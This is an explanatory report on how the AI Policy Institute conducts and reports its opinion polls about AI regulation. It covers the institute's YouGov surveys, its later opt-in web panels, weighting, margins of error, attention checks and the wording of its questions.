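# How the AI Policy Institute conducts its opinion polls, with YouGov and on its own

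## AIPI's polling and its work with YouGov

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that polls voters about artificial intelligence and uses the results to argue for regulation. Daniel Colson founded it in 2023 and still directs it. YouGov, a commercial polling firm, conducted AIPI's first surveys. Since autumn 2023, AIPI has run most of its surveys itself, using respondents from online panels.

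AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 by publishing a poll. Its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, promised to "build relationships with lawmakers by using polling" and said the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI's core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation, a conclusion it had stated before most of its polling began. Advocates commission a good deal of competent polling, so this aim alone does not discredit the results, but it is a reason to find out who wrote the questions, who found the respondents and who decided what to publish.

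AIPI now describes itself in more neutral terms, as an "independent research organization". A separate body, the AI Policy Network, does the lobbying. Colson also founded and directs the Network, which AIPI calls "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". The two work closely together. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026), a release about voters in contested House and Senate races, calls the Network AIPI's "sister advocacy organization" and quotes only Mark Beall, the Network's president of government affairs, on the results. Beall directs the Network's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to a profile by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

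### Panels, weights and tables

Online pollsters draw their respondents from either opt-in or probability-based panels. YouGov's panel is opt-in, and so are the panels AIPI has used since. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Nobody knows how likely a given person was to sign up, so the pollster has to compensate with statistical adjustment. A probability-based panel consists of people the pollster selected at random, for example from a list of home addresses. For the probability-based AmeriSpeak panel, the research organization NORC sampled US households at random, each with a known chance of selection, and then contacted them by mail, email, telephone and in person (AP-NORC, 2023). The panel covers about 97% of the household population.

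The most common adjustment is weighting, which counts some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known population figures. For AIPI's June 2026 poll, AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 55 Hispanic respondents out of 1,007, a little over 5%. Hispanic voters make up 11% of the weighted results in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), so each of those 55 people counted about double.

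In polling, toplines list the questions with the overall result for each, and AIPI adds columns for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Crosstabs break each result down by group, in AIPI's case by gender, party, race, education, presidential vote and age. The toplines of the June 2026 poll are 13 pages long and the crosstabs are 82.

### The two YouGov polls of 2023

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online, in English, from July 18 to 21, 2023, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. AIPI gave the results first to Axios, which published them as *Exclusive poll*. AIPI's own launch release covered general attitudes: worry, trust in technology executives, and views on the speed of development. It held back the questions on specific policies, such as licences for AI developers and labels on generated images, for a second release based on the same 1,001 interviews.

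AIPI also released the results of the next poll in parts. YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters from September 2 to 6 (±3.2 points), and AIPI published some of the answers on September 13 in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* and more on September 19 in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. AIPI presented the September 19 results as "a new poll" and its "third set of data", although the interview dates and sample size match those in the September 13 release. Counting each press release as a separate survey would therefore give four surveys instead of two. In November 2026, AIPI's home page still led with the July figures, without dating them.

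AIPI says it commissioned the polls and YouGov conducted them, which leaves open who wrote the questions. In a note to the September 13 release, AIPI explained that it had simplified its question about open-sourcing models because most respondents would not know what a model's "weights" are (the learned numbers that make it work). So AIPI phrased at least that question. YouGov's staff may have helped with others. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue kept up to January 2024, attributes the September poll to YouGov Blue, the division that serves Democratic and progressive clients. YouGov offers those clients questionnaire design along with sampling, fielding and weighting, but AIPI has not specified which of these services it bought.

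The respondents came from YouGov. According to *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), by the research firm EMARKETER, the July poll was weighted by gender, age, race, education and region, with targets from two Census Bureau surveys, voter registration lists and the 2020 presidential vote.

### How YouGov builds a sample

Any adult living in the United States can join YouGov's panel. According to its *Methodology*, the firm recruits through advertising and partner websites and pays members in points they can exchange for small sums. Members report their age, education, race and voting behavior when they join. YouGov chooses whom to invite to each survey and removes people who rush, contradict themselves or give the same answer to question after question.

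Then comes a step called sample matching, which YouGov (2026) sets out in some detail. YouGov begins with a large file of real people who represent the population, built mainly from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. From this file, the sampling frame, it draws a random "target sample". It does not interview these people and usually has no means of contacting them. For each one it looks for the most similar person among its own respondents, where similarity is a weighted sum of differences:

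$$D(i,j)=\sum_k w_k\,d_k(x_{ik},x_{jk})$$

Here $i$ is a person in the target sample and $j$ is a panelist. Their values on characteristic $k$, such as age, are $x_{ik}$ and $x_{jk}$. The distance between those values is $d_k$, and $w_k$ is the importance YouGov gives to that characteristic. YouGov uses the closest panelist in place of person $i$.

When YouGov polled Arizona for another client, the political group AJP Action, it had 557 usable interviews. It drew 500 random people from its frame and kept the 500 respondents who matched them best, discarding only 57. YouGov must have mostly achieved the right mix of people earlier, when it decided whom to invite.

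After matching, YouGov combines the matched respondents with the frame and fits a logistic regression, which uses each person's characteristics to estimate how likely their record is to come from the frame. It sorts everyone into ten bands by that estimate and weights the respondents so that each band has the same share as in the frame. It may then adjust the weights for demographics and past vote, and it trims very large ones. YouGov used the same matching and regression in a survey for UMass Lowell (2025), with home ownership among the variables.

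All this works if some assumptions hold, and the important one is called ignorability. Among people with identical values on the matching variables, those who joined the panel must answer the survey, on average, as those who did not join would have:

$$E[Y\mid X,\text{panel}]=E[Y\mid X,\text{not in panel}]$$

YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many variables, but it needs closer scrutiny in a poll about AI. Two retired teachers in Ohio might be the same age and race and have voted the same way, but if one fills in online surveys for points and the other avoids computers, they may well differ about AI, and the matching would not account for that. YouGov itself gives computer usage as an example of a variable it cannot match on, because everyone on its panel has some experience of computers. The size of any resulting error is hard to estimate, and its direction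 is unclear because familiarity with technology could make people either keener on AI or more worried by it.

YouGov probably matched the samples for AIPI's 2023 polls, since matching is its usual practice, but neither AIPI's releases nor EMARKETER's note mentions it.

### Client polls and YouGov's own

YouGov also publishes surveys that its editorial staff design. One of these, on AI, ran from March 31 to April 2, 2026 among 1,099 adult citizens. In its opening question, YouGov (2026) asked people how they felt about advances in AI and let them select every word that applied, from "cautious" to "curious". YouGov chooses the topic and wording of its own surveys and publishes them for a general readership, but a client decides whether and how to publish a survey it commissions. The AIPI polls are client surveys, so YouGov's name on them is evidence about the panel and the fieldwork, much weaker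 evidence about the questions, and no evidence about which answers AIPI chose to put in a headline.

### The move to web panels

AIPI's next known poll came seven weeks after the second YouGov survey, and YouGov had no part in it. On October 25 and 26, 2023, AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI policy, surveyed Californians "using web panel respondents", according to AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. AIPI called this its fourth poll and had already counted the September data as its second and third, so it probably released no others in between. The change from YouGov therefore came between September 6 and October 25, 2023.

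AIPI conducted a national poll on President Biden's executive order on AI "using the Lucid platform", according to its release, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's executive order*. Lucid was a marketplace where researchers could buy survey respondents. The release is undated, but AI Impacts lists the poll under October 2023, and Biden signed the order on October 30.

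After that, AIPI mostly did not name its suppliers. It named none in AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, a December 2023 release on the European Union's AI Act, or in AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, from June of what was almost certainly 2024. The toplines in AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* give only the phrase "fielded over web panels", as do those in AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, from a January 2025 poll that AIPI conducted with Transformer, a publication about AI. AIPI named a supplier again, Cint Exchange, in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the June 2026 poll. Cint had bought Lucid in 2021, so the two names belong to one company. There is no record of whether AIPI used it for all the polls in between.

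| Fieldwork | Respondents | Conducted by | Supplier named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 voters | YouGov | YouGov |
| September 2–6, 2023 | 1,118 voters | YouGov | YouGov |
| October 25–26, 2023 | 1,105 Californians | AIPI and Encode Justice | None |
| About October 2023 | 1,132 registered voters | AIPI | Lucid |
| December 13, 2023 | 1,222 voters | AIPI | None |
| May 3, probably 2024 | 1,053 respondents | AIPI | None |
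| June 1–5, probably 2024 | 1,481 voters | AIPI | None |
| January 19–21, 2025 | 1,228 respondents | AIPI with Transformer | None |
| January 17–21, 2026 | 2,830 likely voters, ten House districts | AIPI | None |
| February 2–8, 2026 | 3,969 likely voters, eight states | AIPI | None |
| June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | AIPI | Cint Exchange |

This list is incomplete, though the June 2026 survey appears to be AIPI's latest. AIPI still says it polls "through collaborations with leading polling firms", but YouGov is the only polling firm it names in any of these releases. The releases also name Encode Justice and Transformer, which were partners, and Lucid and Cint, which sell access to respondents.

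AIPI has not explained the change in its releases. Speed is one plausible reason. YouGov took four or five days for each poll, while AIPI has often finished in one or two, which helps an organization that wants results while a bill or an executive order is in the news. The change also meant a loss of outside control. In 2023 an established pollster administered the polls, but by June 2026 AIPI was designing the questionnaire, administering it and publishing the results under its own name.

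### The 2023 validation study

The AI Policy Institute responds to that worry in the June 2026 report by citing a 2023 test. It says it commissioned YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording and the same target population, and that the results "tracked closely across items". It concludes that its panel method gives estimates consistent with those of an established pollster.

The claim may well be true, but it is hard to check. AIPI does not give the number of questions, the dates, the sample sizes or the size of any difference, and no item-by-item figures appear to be public. Without a figure, "closely" is hard to interpret, because two polls of this size can differ by about five points on a question through sampling chance alone. The timing is also puzzling. AIPI's known web-panel polls begin in late October 2023, after both of the published YouGov surveys, so either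 YouGov repeated the questions in the last weeks of the year or AIPI had run earlier surveys that it never released.

The May 3 web-panel poll allows a rough comparison with the two YouGov surveys because it repeats at least eight of their questions, as far as the wording can be matched from published summaries. Some results are nearly the same. For example, 55% of YouGov's respondents and 53% of AIPI's agreed that they felt afraid of AI. Others differ more. Agreement that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress was 62% in the YouGov poll and 50% in AIPI's, while opposition to open-sourcing powerful models was 47% in YouGov's and 56% in AIPI's. Five of the eight gaps exceed the six points or so that chance would explain, and they do not all run in the same direction. But the polls were at least eight months apart, so opinion may have changed, and AIPI described the later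 sample only as "respondents", whereas YouGov had interviewed voters. The comparison can't refute the validation study, but it suggests that readers should want to see the study's figures.

Even a perfect match would settle less than it seems to. Suppose the true share of voters who favor some policy is $p$. Each poll misses it by an error $s$ that the two have in common, plus an error of its own, $a$ for AIPI's panel and $y$ for YouGov's:

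$$(p+s+a)-(p+s+y)=a-y$$

The shared error, $s$, cancels out of the difference between the two polls' results. If that difference is small on question after question, AIPI's supplier is probably doing about as well as YouGov's panel, which is useful to know because a cheap marketplace could easily have done worse. But $s$ could still be any size. It includes error from differences between people who sign up for surveys and those who never would, and from any slant in the questions, because YouGov used AIPI's wording. To estimate $s$, AIPI would need an outside check, such as putting the same questions to a probability-based panel, and it reports no such test.

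## How respondents are recruited, weighted and counted

AIPI has published more about the methods of its June 2026 poll than about those of its earlier web-panel surveys. For the June poll, it interviewed 1,007 people on June 10 and 11, described them as likely voters, and reported a margin of error of ±4.2 points.

### Buying respondents on an exchange

The AI Policy Institute says the respondents came from opt-in panels through Cint Exchange, a marketplace where many panel owners offer their members and researchers pay for interviews. Cint says in *How it works* that the platform "automates getting surveys to the right people". It reports more than 800 suppliers and over 200 million completed surveys a year, and advertises that a client can launch a project in two minutes.

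The researcher typically specifies whom to survey, such as American adults, and may set quotas for age or sex. When a panel member looks for a survey to take, software sends them to one they seem to qualify for. If that survey is full or screens them out, the software can send them to another. As a result, "sample can come from anywhere and be redirected anywhere", according to *Evaluating Sample Suppliers in the Digital Age*, a newsletter article from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters. The article adds that buyers know much less about this than suppliers do. Two AIPI polls bought on the same exchange could therefore draw on quite different mixtures of panels.

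AIPI describes no equivalent of YouGov's selective invitations and sample matching, so its weights have to do most of the correcting.

### Who counts as a likely voter

AIPI does not disclose how it decides who is a likely voter. Its toplines contain 35 questions, none about registration or plans to vote. If AIPI screened people on either, it used questions it has not published.

The poll did not require respondents to have voted before. In the AI Policy Institute toplines, 823 respondents (82% of the sample) said they had voted in the 2024 presidential election, and weighting raised that share to 95%. AIPI's "likely voters" are therefore mostly 2024 voters. The two larger polls of early 2026 show the same pattern. In ten contested House districts, 2,091 of 2,830 respondents (74%) had voted, and weighting raised that to 93% (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Toplines*, 2026). In eight states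 with competitive Senate races, weighting raised the share from 71% to 94%.

This weighting choice affects the results a little. Among the 245 respondents to the June poll who did not vote in 2024 or backed a minor candidate, 43% supported government safety testing of AI models, compared with 59% of the whole weighted sample. If AIPI had counted those 245 in proportion to their numbers, overall support would have been about 56%.

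### The weights

AIPI weighted the June sample on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It does not name its method, but pollsters usually do this by raking. The software adjusts the weights until one variable, such as gender, matches its target, then does the same for the next, such as race. Each adjustment can slightly disturb the earlier matches, so the software repeats the cycle until all the variables match their targets.

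AIPI has not published individual weights, but its files allow a reader to work out the average weight of a group:

$$\bar w_g=\frac{n\,W_g}{n_g}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the whole sample, $n_g$ is the number of respondents in group $g$, and $W_g$ is the group's share of the weighted results. The counts below come from the AI Policy Institute crosstabs.

| Group | Respondents | Weighted share | Average weight |
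|---|---|---|---|
| White | 702 | 71% | 1.0 |
| Black | 185 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Hispanic | 55 | 11% | 2.0 |
| Asian or other | 65 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 320 | 37% | 1.2 |
| No bachelor's degree | 687 | 63% | 0.9 |
| Voted in 2024 | 823 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Did not vote, or not sure | 183 | 5% | 0.3 |

The exchange supplied more than three times as many Black respondents as Hispanic ones, and AIPI weighted the two groups to the same size. One Hispanic respondent therefore counts as much as three or four Black respondents. A respondent who voted in 2024 counts about four times as much as one who did not.

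Weighting of this kind is routine, but AIPI does not say where its targets come from. The Census Bureau publishes how many adults are Hispanic, but there is no official count of likely voters, so AIPI must have estimated that population or used someone else's estimate.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has also changed the variables it weights on. In the May 3 poll, probably from 2024, it weighted on education, gender, race, the 2020 election result and "survey engagement". It used the same list for a California poll on July 9, 2024, whose toplines appear in Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The Future of Life Institute campaigns on risks from AI, and SB 1047 was a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. AIPI did not define survey engagement, which may have been an early version of the attention-check adjustment or a measure of how often people take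 surveys. Neither list included age. The change in weighting could therefore explain some of the difference between AIPI's 2024 and 2026 results, particularly on questions where young and old people disagree.

### What the margin of error implies

Weighting makes a sample less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. YouGov prints its formula for this in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a poll it ran for an advocacy group:

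$$m=100\sqrt{\frac{1+CV^2}{n}}$$

Here $m$ is the margin in percentage points, $n$ is the number of respondents, and $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). If everyone counts equally, $CV$ is zero and 1,000 people give a margin of about ±3.2 points. Weighting increases the variance of an estimate by a factor of $1+CV^2$, called the design effect. The weights in that YouGov poll had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the design effect was 1.14.

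AIPI does not publish its formula or the spread of its weights. But if it calculates margins as YouGov does, the design effect $D$ follows from the margin it reports, and so does the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

$$D=n\left(\frac{m}{100}\right)^2,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

For June 2026, $D$ is 1,007 × 0.042², or about 1.8, and the effective sample is about 570.

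| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | Inferred design effect | Inferred effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 | ±3.3 | 1.1 | 920 |
| YouGov for AIPI, September 2023 | 1,118 | ±3.2 | 1.1 | 980 |
| AIPI, May 3, probably 2024 | 1,053 | ±4.9 | 2.5 | 420 |
| AIPI, California, July 2024 | 1,000 | ±5.2 | 2.7 | 370 |
| AIPI, House districts, January 2026 | 2,830 | ±2.4 | 1.6 | 1,740 |
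| AIPI, Senate states, February 2026 | 3,969 | ±2.1 | 1.8 | 2,270 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.8 | 570 |

The last two columns are inferences, and rounding in the published margins of error makes them slightly imprecise. The printed formula multiplies the standard error by 2. If AIPI actually uses 1.96, every figure in those columns is off by 4%.

YouGov controls whom it invites, so its samples arrive close to their targets and need little weighting. AIPI's samples need much more. In the California poll, weighting left 1,000 interviews with about the precision of a simple random sample of 370. To its credit, AIPI seems to account for this in its margins of error. The textbook formula, which ignores weighting, would have given a margin of ±3.1 points in June.

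The differences in race and 2024 vote shown above would alone produce a design effect of only about 1.3. Age, education and combinations of characteristics must account for some of the rest, and the penalty for failing attention checks may account for much of it.

### Why the margin rests on an assumption

Pollsters calculate the margin of error for a probability-based panel from the random draw. An opt-in panel has no random draw, so they have to base the margin on modelling assumptions, as Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* explains.

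AAPOR's *Guidance on Reporting Precision for Nonprobability Samples* (2016) gives the main assumption behind a margin of error for such samples, which is that the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased. As with YouGov's matching, this requires panel members to answer as similar people outside the panel would, but AIPI can define "similar" only by its five weighting variables. AAPOR suggests that pollsters state the assumption next to the margin and say whether anybody has tested it. AIPI states only the margin, though its 2023 comparison with YouGov is at least a partial test of its method.

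AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy* gives a rule of thumb that the real potential for error is about twice the reported margin, which would be about eight points for the June poll. The rule comes from election polling, and AAPOR notes that issue polls have remained accurate even when election polls have been wrong. An error that large would hardly matter to AIPI's main result, in which 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. But it would matter to the question on local data centers, where 47% would allow them with AI guardrails and 38% would not allow them at all. Sampling error alone on that nine-point lead is nearly eight points.

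### Districts, states and small groups

The AI Policy Institute used the same method for its House and Senate polls. The House poll's margin of error of ±2.4 points applies only to all ten districts combined, and the Senate poll's margin of ±2.1 points applies only to all the states combined. The House districts average 283 respondents each, which gives a margin of about ±7.6 points for a typical district at the inferred design effect.

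The state samples range from 328 people in Alaska to 572 in Michigan, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026). AIPI appears to have weighted the states by number of interviews, not by population, when pooling them. Black voters make up 14% of the pooled results, which is roughly what the state figures produce if each respondent counts equally. Weighting by population would give a higher figure, because the states with the largest Black shares (Georgia, North Carolina, Michigan and Ohio) also have the most voters. With this weighting by interviews, Alaska has more than half as much influence on the results as Georgia, which has over ten times as many voters. A headline figure such as "81% in states with competitive Senate races" is therefore closer to an average of AIPI's interviews than to an average of those states' voters.

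The crosstabs also split each state by party, which leaves 46 Democrats in the Alaska sample. The margin of error for this group would be about ±20 points. Women make up 88% of the group after weighting, so the weights evidently did not balance gender within such a small group.

AIPI's June report says the smallest groups it presents have roughly 200 to 400 members. That is true of its charts, but the crosstabs published with it include smaller groups, such as the 55 Hispanic respondents. For a question on which party independents lean towards, the crosstabs give percentages based on 14 people.

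### Bogus respondents and attention checks

Opt-in surveys pay people to finish, and some respondents click through without reading, while others run many accounts. In a hypothetical example from Pew Research Center, someone with five AI-run accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, makes $30,000 a month. NORC's literature review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) puts fraud at an estimated 15–30% across market research.

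*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 adults, conducted in November 2024. The respondents came from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, part of the same commercial supply of respondents that AIPI has used. Mercer asked four questions about whether people had ever done things that practically nobody has. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

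Respondents who failed a trap question also tended to say yes to other questions. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Removing those who failed a trap question cut this to 1%. In an earlier Pew study, the comparable share in probability-based panels was 1% to 2%.

AIPI embeds attention checks in its surveys and gives less weight to people who fail them. One reason to reduce their weight instead of removing them is that a badly designed check also catches honest respondents. But Mercer reports that standard quality checks and many attention checks miss most bogus respondents, so how well this method works depends a good deal on what AIPI asks. AIPI does not publish its checks, how many people failed, or how much weight they lost. It also does not say whether it applied the penalty before or after matching the demographic targets.

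The problem is worst in the groups that weighting enlarges. Mercer's trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents. Many of them were probably not Hispanic, since bogus respondents often claim to belong to groups that researchers want. If some of AIPI's 55 Hispanic respondents were bogus and passed its checks, weighting would have roughly doubled their influence.

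The June files contain another possible sign of random clicking. Of the 823 people who said they voted in 2024, 61 (7%) named a candidate other than Harris or Trump, and weighting reduced their share to 2%. Respondents who clicked at random would inflate the minor-party share, but people who join panels might also have unusual politics.

The effect on AIPI's results is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $b$ of respondents is bogus and picks a given answer at rate $r$, while genuine respondents pick it at rate $t$. The observed result is

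$$o=(1-b)\,t+b\,r$$

These estimates use Mercer's figure of 18% for $b$ and ignore AIPI's attention-check penalty. In June, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. If every bogus respondent agreed, agreement among genuine respondents would be 83%. Another question offered a choice between safety standards and no regulation. If bogus respondents picked at random among its three answers, they would have lowered support for standards from 88% to the observed 78%. They would also account for most of the 8% who chose no regulation, so bogus answers may make up most of a small minority even when they leave a large majority in place.

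AI makes the checks less reliable. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to estimate how many such respondents are already taking surveys, using 12 tests on seven platforms. The five tests that worked relied on things like typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and none was an ordinary attention check.

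On Cint Theorem, another Cint service, 11.8% of respondents failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers had watched take the survey in person. The Cint sample had only 76 people, so 11.8% is nine respondents. Rates on the other platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41%. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also found little AI assistance on Prolific, though researchers routinely approved the submissions that had it. Contamination evidently varies a great deal by supplier. Cint says it scores respondents individually to detect fraud, but AIPI does not report whether it added any protection beyond the attention checks.

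### What AIPI discloses

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) lists what a pollster should disclose when it releases results, and AIPI's June release discloses some of these items. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code, and AAPOR expects all other survey researchers to follow it too.

| AAPOR item | AIPI's June 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and researcher | AIPI as researcher; no separate funder |
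| Question wording | Full text of 35 questions; no attention checks or voter screen |
| Population | "Likely voters", without the rule |
| Recruitment | Opt-in panels from Cint Exchange; nothing on quotas or rewards |
| Mode, language and dates | Online, June 10–11; no language |
| Precision | ±4.2 points; no formula, model or assumptions |
| Weighting | Five variables; no target figures, sources or method |
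| Data quality | Attention checks; no wording, failure rate or size of penalty |
| Limitations | Wider margins for subgroups; nothing on errors other than sampling |

AIPI now discloses more than it used to. Its 2024 toplines did not name a supplier or describe the panels as opt-in. AIPI also goes beyond the AAPOR code by immediately publishing the unweighted size of every subgroup, which the code asks for only within 30 days of a request. Outsiders need those counts to calculate the average weights above.

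AIPI does not meet the code's standard for reporting precision. Under the code, a pollster with an opt-in sample should publish a margin of error only with a detailed description of the underlying model. Otherwise the pollster should state that the sample is non-probability, that no measure of precision is given, and how this may affect the conclusions. A 16-page AIPI report omits the margin-of-error formula, the range of the weights and the sources of the weighting targets, all of which YouGov includes in its two-page toplines for Economic Security Project Action.

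AIPI says in that report that it used split-sample experiments, in which random parts of the sample see different wordings, and points to a set of eight questions on federal oversight. This is hard to reconcile with the crosstabs, which show that at least six of the eight questions went to at least 1,006 of the 1,007 respondents.

The most serious gaps in AIPI's disclosures are how it decides who counts as a voter and how it penalizes respondents who fail attention checks. Readers can estimate the design effect from the published margin of error, but they can't tell whom AIPI screened out or whose answers it gave less weight.

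## How questions are worded and results reported

Readers can examine the wording of AIPI's June 2026 questions much more closely than the poll's sample. Most of the policy questions follow one of three formats.

### Three question formats

In eight questions, AIPI describes a policy, summarizes supporters' and opponents' arguments, and asks whether the respondent supports it. One question is about a bill that would require companies to run safety tests before releasing the most powerful AI systems. Respondents read that supporters expect the bill to prevent large-scale harm, and that opponents expect it to slow innovation and give the government too much control. In AIPI's toplines, 71% support the bill and 13% oppose it.

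In ten forced-choice questions, respondents pick one of two described positions or "not sure." When AIPI asked them to choose between required government review of advanced models and voluntary review, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary.

The other three ask people to agree or disagree with a bare statement, such as "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Here 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. AIPI acknowledges that it did not specify what kind of off switch it meant.

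Agreement with the three statements presented without arguments ranged from 82% to 86%, while support in the eight questions with arguments ranged from 55% to 71%. The questions cover different subjects, so the format can't explain the whole gap. But an off switch is easier to accept when nobody has mentioned its possible drawbacks.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The result of a forced choice depends heavily on the other option. AIPI showed this itself by offering the same policies in different pairs.

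| First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI stronger than today's | No regulation | 63–17 |
| Ban on AI stronger than today's | Mandatory standards | 21–66 |
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78–8 |
| No local data centers | Data centers, no AI-specific rules | 57–21 |
| No local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38–47 |
| Data centers with AI guardrails | Data centers, no AI-specific rules | 73–6 |

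Essentially the same people answered all six questions, so at least 42% of the weighted sample must have chosen the ban on stronger AI over no regulation but not over mandatory standards. An advocate who quoted only the first result could claim that 63% of voters want to halt AI development, but AIPI interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which fits the other results.

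The pairs give a clear ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last, but they do not show how strongly people hold these preferences. The size of each majority also depends on how extreme the losing option is. AIPI's "no regulation" option places all responsibility for illegal activity on users rather than on the companies that build the models, and only 8% preferred it to standards. When AIPI offered milder alternatives to oversight, such as voluntary review or company-led standards, between 19% and 24% chose them, and the share for oversight fell from 78% to between 62% and 69%. These lower figures are still large majorities, and they are a better guide to the debate in Washington.

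The data-center questions are harder to interpret because they combine whether a town should accept a data center with how the government should regulate AI models. These issues are largely separate, since models can run anywhere. AIPI's guardrails option also includes job protections such as worker retraining. The 19-point drop in support for a local ban might come from people who care about AI safety, want help for workers, or prefer a compromise.

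### The claim of balanced wording

The AI Policy Institute's questions only partly fit its description of them. It says it paired each forced-choice option "against its strongest objection" and used "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items".

The eight support-or-oppose questions present both sides, often fairly. The question on shared international safety standards includes the warning that such agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies while China carries on without restrictions. These standards had the lowest support of the eight proposals, at 55%, with 26% opposed.

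But seven of the ten forced choices, including all six in the table above, contain no objection to either option. The description of mandatory standards mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but leaves out cost, delay and red tape. AIPI nevertheless introduces these results by saying that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". Respondents could choose a rival policy, but these seven questions gave them no argument against regulation.

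The statement on losing control of AI is the least balanced. It combines the claim that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as AI grows more powerful with the claim that Congress should ensure a response, and respondents can give only one answer to both. Someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it has no accurate answer, and neither does someone who thinks the risk is serious but would leave it to engineers. The 84% who agreed may include many people from both groups, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many voters expect a loss of control.

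The order of the options could also affect answers. The toplines list required safeguards second in every forced choice that includes them, and they put supporters' arguments before critics' in all eight support-or-oppose questions. AIPI may have randomized the order on screen, but its files do not mention this. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) includes an instruction to randomize the first two answers to its question on excitement and concern about AI. If AIPI used a fixed order, the effect could go either way, since respondents would always have seen critics' arguments last.

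The AI Policy Institute crosstabs also show that the published questions were not part of the split-sample experiments AIPI says it ran, because at least 1,005 of the 1,007 respondents answered each policy question. For comparison, GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire from an academic survey of American attitudes to AI, states that the researchers assigned respondents to experimental groups at random and with equal probability.

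AIPI asked every respondent the same series of related questions. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight of them, which is useful evidence that the majority does not depend on one phrase. But the eight questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range combines the effects of wording and substance. Respondents who have just endorsed one kind of safety review may also endorse the next to stay consistent.

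### Agreement bias and opinions formed on the spot

Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement in a poll. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias, and it would inflate all three of AIPI's agree-or-disagree results.

It is hard to tell how large this effect is for questions about AI. AI Impacts lists a 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked about the same statement on extinction risk in two ways. When people could agree or disagree, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When they could support or oppose it, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. That suggests the word "agree" does not distort the results much by itself. However, both versions presented only one side, so people inclined to say yes could do so in either. A better test would give half the sample the opposite statement.

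A rougher comparison comes from AIPI's July 2023 poll, in which 82% agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". When the same respondents read brief arguments and chose between government regulation and industry self-regulation, 57% chose government and 18% chose industry. People can distrust executives without trusting the government, so agreement bias may not explain all of the 25-point difference. But using the 82% as a measure of support for regulation would overstate that support.

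Many respondents have no opinion until a survey asks for one, and then form it from the information in the question. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) found answers about extinction risk so sensitive to framing that it questioned whether true attitudes on the subject exist. Answers about slowing AI down were similarly sensitive in the July 2023 poll. Depending on the question, the share in favor was 82% ("go slowly and deliberately"), 72% ("slow down"), 62% (progress "stopped or significantly slowed") or 49% (a legally enforced pause). Respondents evidently noticed the differences, since support fell as the proposals became more drastic, but they did not have a single opinion on "slowing AI" that a pollster could report as one number.

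### The polls on SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, is the best case for studying these effects. At least four pollsters asked about it between May and September 2024, and most worked for someone with a stake in the result.

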